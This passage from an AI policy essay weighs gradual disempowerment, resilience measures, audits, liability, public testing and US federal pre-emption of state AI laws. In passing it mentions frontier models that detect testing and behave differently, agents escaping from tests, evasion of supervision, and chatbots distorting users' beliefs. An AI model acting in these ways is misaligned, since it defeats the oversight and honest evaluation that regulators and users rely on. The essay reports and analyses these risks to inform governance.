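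The fifth step depends on what "control" means. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may have the legal authority and physical ability to switch a system off, but be unable to do so in practice because it has no workable alternative. By that standard, a government should ask whether it could actually take a task back from AI, rather than whether it has the right to.

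*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares the process to what happens in "rentier states", which live mainly on oil income and so have less reason to look after their citizens. It gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples, and claims that most of their people live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have shared enough of their oil money to make most citizens fairly comfortable. But those citizens have very little say in how they are governed, so the comparison works better as a warning about lost political power than about lost income. Norway also has a lot of oil, but it was a democracy long before it found any. This somewhat supports the paper's conclusion that governments should pass a tax on AI use early, while they still have an incentive to.

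There is little direct evidence that AI has started this process. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, searched 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, for any that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or lead to actions at odds with the user's values. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In some of the worst cases, users sent messages that Claude had written for them, then regretted it and made comments such as "it wasn't me".

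Moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but only in conversations that users chose to rate, and the mix of users who give ratings may have changed. Users rated conversations with such cases more favorably than average, so a company that trains its models to please users could make the problem worse.

The study concerns individuals' judgement, not whether institutions still need people. Someone can follow a chatbot's advice for years and still have a job that the economy depends on. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the two may be linked, though they haven't tested this. In their account, people working with AI may outcompete people working alone, even if the results reflect human values less well.

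### Would people let it happen?

One objection, from the essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is that if AI does all the work but people own it, all the income still goes to people. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them at more than 50%. The essay therefore predicts that a small group of owners and officials will become extremely powerful, rather than that everyone will lose control. Its guess is that if AI is technically aligned, the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

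This seems a good reply to the claim that everyone would lose power, but people who own no shares would find little comfort in it. The proposed tax also depends on a government willing to impose it, and in the example above that willingness declines with each step. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, said in an interview with Rob Wiblin that even a personal AI perfectly aligned with its owner wouldn't solve the problem, because ordinary competition would still create a race to the bottom.

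The same essay argues for leaving the problem until later. A sudden takeover might leave no time to respond, but people would understand a gradual loss of influence much better once it had begun, and could use powerful AI to help. This argument is serious, but it assumes that people will notice a slow change while they can still reverse it. Social media feeds became entrenched before researchers could measure most of their effects, and in the tax example, voters notice only once changing course is already very expensive.

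In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit describe societies sliding towards disaster as each change reinforces the next, without meaningful opposition. People interpret what is happening to them and act on it, sometimes with large effects. For example, a solvent bank can fail because its customers believe it will. Jedlička expects similar reactions to AI, including political movements against it, and thinks the greatest disruption could come from conflict over AI systems that people expect but that don't yet exist.

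There are already signs of this resistance, such as the petition that stopped a data centre in Pennsylvania. Kasirzadeh's model allows for temporary recoveries, but she assumes that society becomes more fragile overall. If Jedlička's criticism is right, a smooth decline is less likely, but the future is not much safer, because violent conflict over AI could also weaken the institutions that have to govern it.

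### Resilience

In a November 2026 essay, Kapoor and colleagues chart responses to AI by how seriously people take its potential to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles between a new capability and its effects. Many AI executives take the potential seriously but not the obstacles. So do some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing down capabilities. Others see the obstacles clearly but treat existing professions and rules as fixed, and want AI to fit around them.

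Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan want more work that takes both aims seriously. For example, if AI speeds up drug discovery, clinical trials will still take years, so they think researchers should also ask how to make drug testing more efficient. Aligning the models is only one of the many defences they favour against AI's risks, and they call resilience the most neglected.

Gradual disempowerment complicates this position because some obstacles exist only where a task needs people, and being needed gives people influence. Speeding up a drug trial takes little influence away from anyone, but running a benefits office without officials might reduce people's influence.

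Resilience is a society's ability to absorb and recover from harms, including ones nobody predicted. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) distinguish between changing AI capabilities, for instance by training a model to refuse dangerous requests, and adapting society to capabilities that exist anyway. They want more adaptation mainly because AI gets cheaper to build. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later a company offered to match its performance for a tenth of that. As more people become able to build a given model, supervising them all becomes impractical for governments, and eventually intrusive. Restricting a model's knowledge of viruses may also hinder scientists trying to cure diseases.

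Bernardi and colleagues describe three points at which society can adapt. It can make a harmful use of AI less likely (avoidance), stop that use from succeeding (defence), or limit the damage once it has succeeded (remedy). The table gives some of their examples.

| | Targeted phishing emails | AI fakes in an election | Cyberattack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Make staff contact details harder to find | Check that social media accounts belong to people | Detect intrusions better |
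| Defence | Train staff and flag suspicious emails | Run awareness campaigns and label where content came from | Use AI to defend networks |
| Remedy | Plant false documents so that stolen files are less useful | Investigate, and rerun the election in extreme cases | Build in spare capacity and plan rapid repairs |

These measures can serve both aims. A hospital that trains its staff to recognise phishing, limits access to sensitive records and practises restoring its systems is safer from today's criminals. It is also better prepared for much more capable AI hackers, as long as their attacks resemble the ones it has practised for. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current resilience efforts as uneven and largely untested.

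Resilience helps much less against irreversible harm. Remedies are useless after extinction, so only avoidance and defence can help. A government could require companies that make DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, which might stop an attacker before a pandemic starts. But such a defence has to work every time. If it stops 99% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts gets through is about 63%. A hospital can tolerate that risk from phishing because it can restore its records.

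"Resilience" also covers two aims that can conflict. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) notes a tension between coping, which preserves a system as it is, and adapting, which may mean changing it. A benefits office whose software recovers from every fault within an hour copes well, but that reliability may make officials less willing to replace the software when it treats people unfairly.

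The ability to manage without AI is the most useful kind of resilience against gradual disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends independent fallback systems, people who retain the necessary skills, and tested procedures for switching over. For example, a clinic could have its doctors do some colonoscopies without AI every week. Patients would then be safer during a software failure, and the clinic would still be able to stop using AI. But a clinic that skips this practice can treat more patients for the same money, so it will probably have to be required or subsidized.

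### Reporting, audits, liability and public testing

Incident reports reduce harm by helping others fix the fault that caused it. If chatbot companies had to report conversations in which a model encouraged a suicidal user, their competitors could check for the same failure. Reports of agents escaping from tests could similarly reveal a weakness before more capable agents exploit it. A high reporting threshold can defeat this purpose. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, didn't qualify under California's law. Slow changes, such as a country's budget coming to depend on AI firms, are harder to catch because there is no incident to report. To notice this kind of dependence, a government would need regular statistics on where its revenue comes from and which offices could still work without AI.

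An outside audit is useful because the auditor doesn't profit from the product. Independent researchers exposed the failures of Epic's sepsis model, for example. An auditor with access to a frontier model before its release could also look for dangerous hacking skills or attempts to evade supervision.

Both kinds of audit need independence and a legal right to examine the system, so one law could establish them. But auditing a hiring screener requires knowledge of recruitment and discrimination law, while auditing a frontier model may require expert hacking skills. Both kinds of audit can also give misleading results when a system behaves differently in tests than in real use, as happened with Amsterdam's welfare model and can happen with a frontier model that detects it is being tested.

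Liability gives a company a financial reason to prevent harm. That could lead a vendor to test its screener for bias, and a developer to secure the environment where it tests dangerous models. But a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $100 million. A $1 billion precaution that removed the risk would be well worth it for society but a bad investment for the company. Like other case-by-case enforcement, liability also doesn't address harm that comes from many lawful decisions combined.

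A government that can test AI systems itself doesn't have to rely on companies' accounts of what they do. Its engineers might find a bias in a welfare model before it harms anyone. They could also have assessed the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's withdrawal and published a finding, which would have given outsiders some way to judge the order. The main weakness is that such a team usually works on its ministry's priorities. A laboratory set up for national security may become very good at testing for biological weapons risks but never test a hiring screener.

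### What opponents agreed on

Some of these measures have the support of people who disagree sharply about AI's future. In November 2025 Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by the writers on both sides. Several of them had spent two days at a workshop that July looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find so few.

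They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, by which they meant AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if companies developed and deployed such AI within a decade, the results would not be normal at all.

Some of their other shared forecasts are now out of date. They thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries on its own. AI has since solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, and the *AI 2027* group now expects much faster progress.

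Their policy recommendations don't depend on those dates:

- People should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and no current system should have autonomous control over critical systems, including nuclear weapons and government decision-making.
- Developers of frontier models should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should examine the models during training as well as at the end.
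- Whistleblowers need stronger protection, and independent researchers need a legal safe harbour for testing models.
- Governments should build the expertise to follow AI's progress and spread, and should watch for any company that is rapidly improving its AI in secret.
- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders can learn to use it.

This list is useful because a legislator could support most of it without deciding whose forecasts to believe. But the agreement is between two views of the future, not between people who would prioritize future capabilities and people who would prioritize present harms. The statement doesn't mention discrimination or the treatment of workers, and Gebru and her colleagues would probably want to know who benefits from the spread of AI before calling it good.

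The agreement on critical systems may also be temporary. *AI 2027* adds that it might make sense to hand important decisions to AI one day, after rigorous proof that it is aligned or adequately controlled. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further, suggesting that it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to aligned AI, because humans are selfish and often incompetent. Anyone who worries about gradual disempowerment would reject that, since people might be unable to take control back if they were wrong about the AI's alignment.

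### Staff and time

Even measures that serve both aims need people to carry them out. Suppose a hypothetical regulator has ten testers, who can do 120 months of work a year in total. If testing a frontier model takes ten months of work and testing a hiring product takes two, the team could test five hiring products in the time it spends on one frontier model. If companies release 12 frontier models a year, testing them all would take up the whole team's time.

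A shared law on audits doesn't remove this conflict, and it may hide it. A minister can announce that the regulator will examine both kinds of system, while the regulator examines only one. Separate budgets would make the choice visible and protect the less fashionable work, though a small country might struggle to recruit two teams. Making companies pay for outside audits of their products would also help, as long as the regulator chose the auditor. Money alone would not solve the problem at first, because few people can do this work.

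### Federal rules in exchange for state laws

In the United States, the two aims also compete in Congress. Congress could override, or pre-empt, state law as part of a bargain in which AI companies accept federal safety rules.

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind and freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also put existing federal AI programmes into law, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.

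How much the two aims conflict depends on which state laws the freeze would cover. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) also describes them as laws related to AI development. Read narrowly, that means mainly the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The federal audits would replace some of what those laws do, and job applicants would lose little. But companies that sell hiring software also develop AI, and Colorado's law places duties on the developers of such products. If the freeze covers laws like Colorado's, Congress would be suspending protection for applicants in return for protection against catastrophe. During the three years, many more employers could also build their recruitment around software that no state has checked.

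The draft satisfied neither camp. Tech Times reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours of its release. A safety group said the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Congress could order frontier audits without freezing state laws. It could override only those state laws that regulate the same models for the same risks, leaving states free to protect applicants, tenants and patients. The two aims conflict because companies want a single national set of rules, and legislators who want audits have little else to offer them. People who put future capabilities first therefore have to decide how much of other people's protection they are willing to trade for audits.

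So far there has been no trade. Congress had already rejected a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and the state laws remain in place in early December 2026. The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase those laws, and has contested every federal attempt at pre-emption since December 2025 (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Democrats made gains in the November midterm elections. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive, but thinks the Democratic gains could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight.
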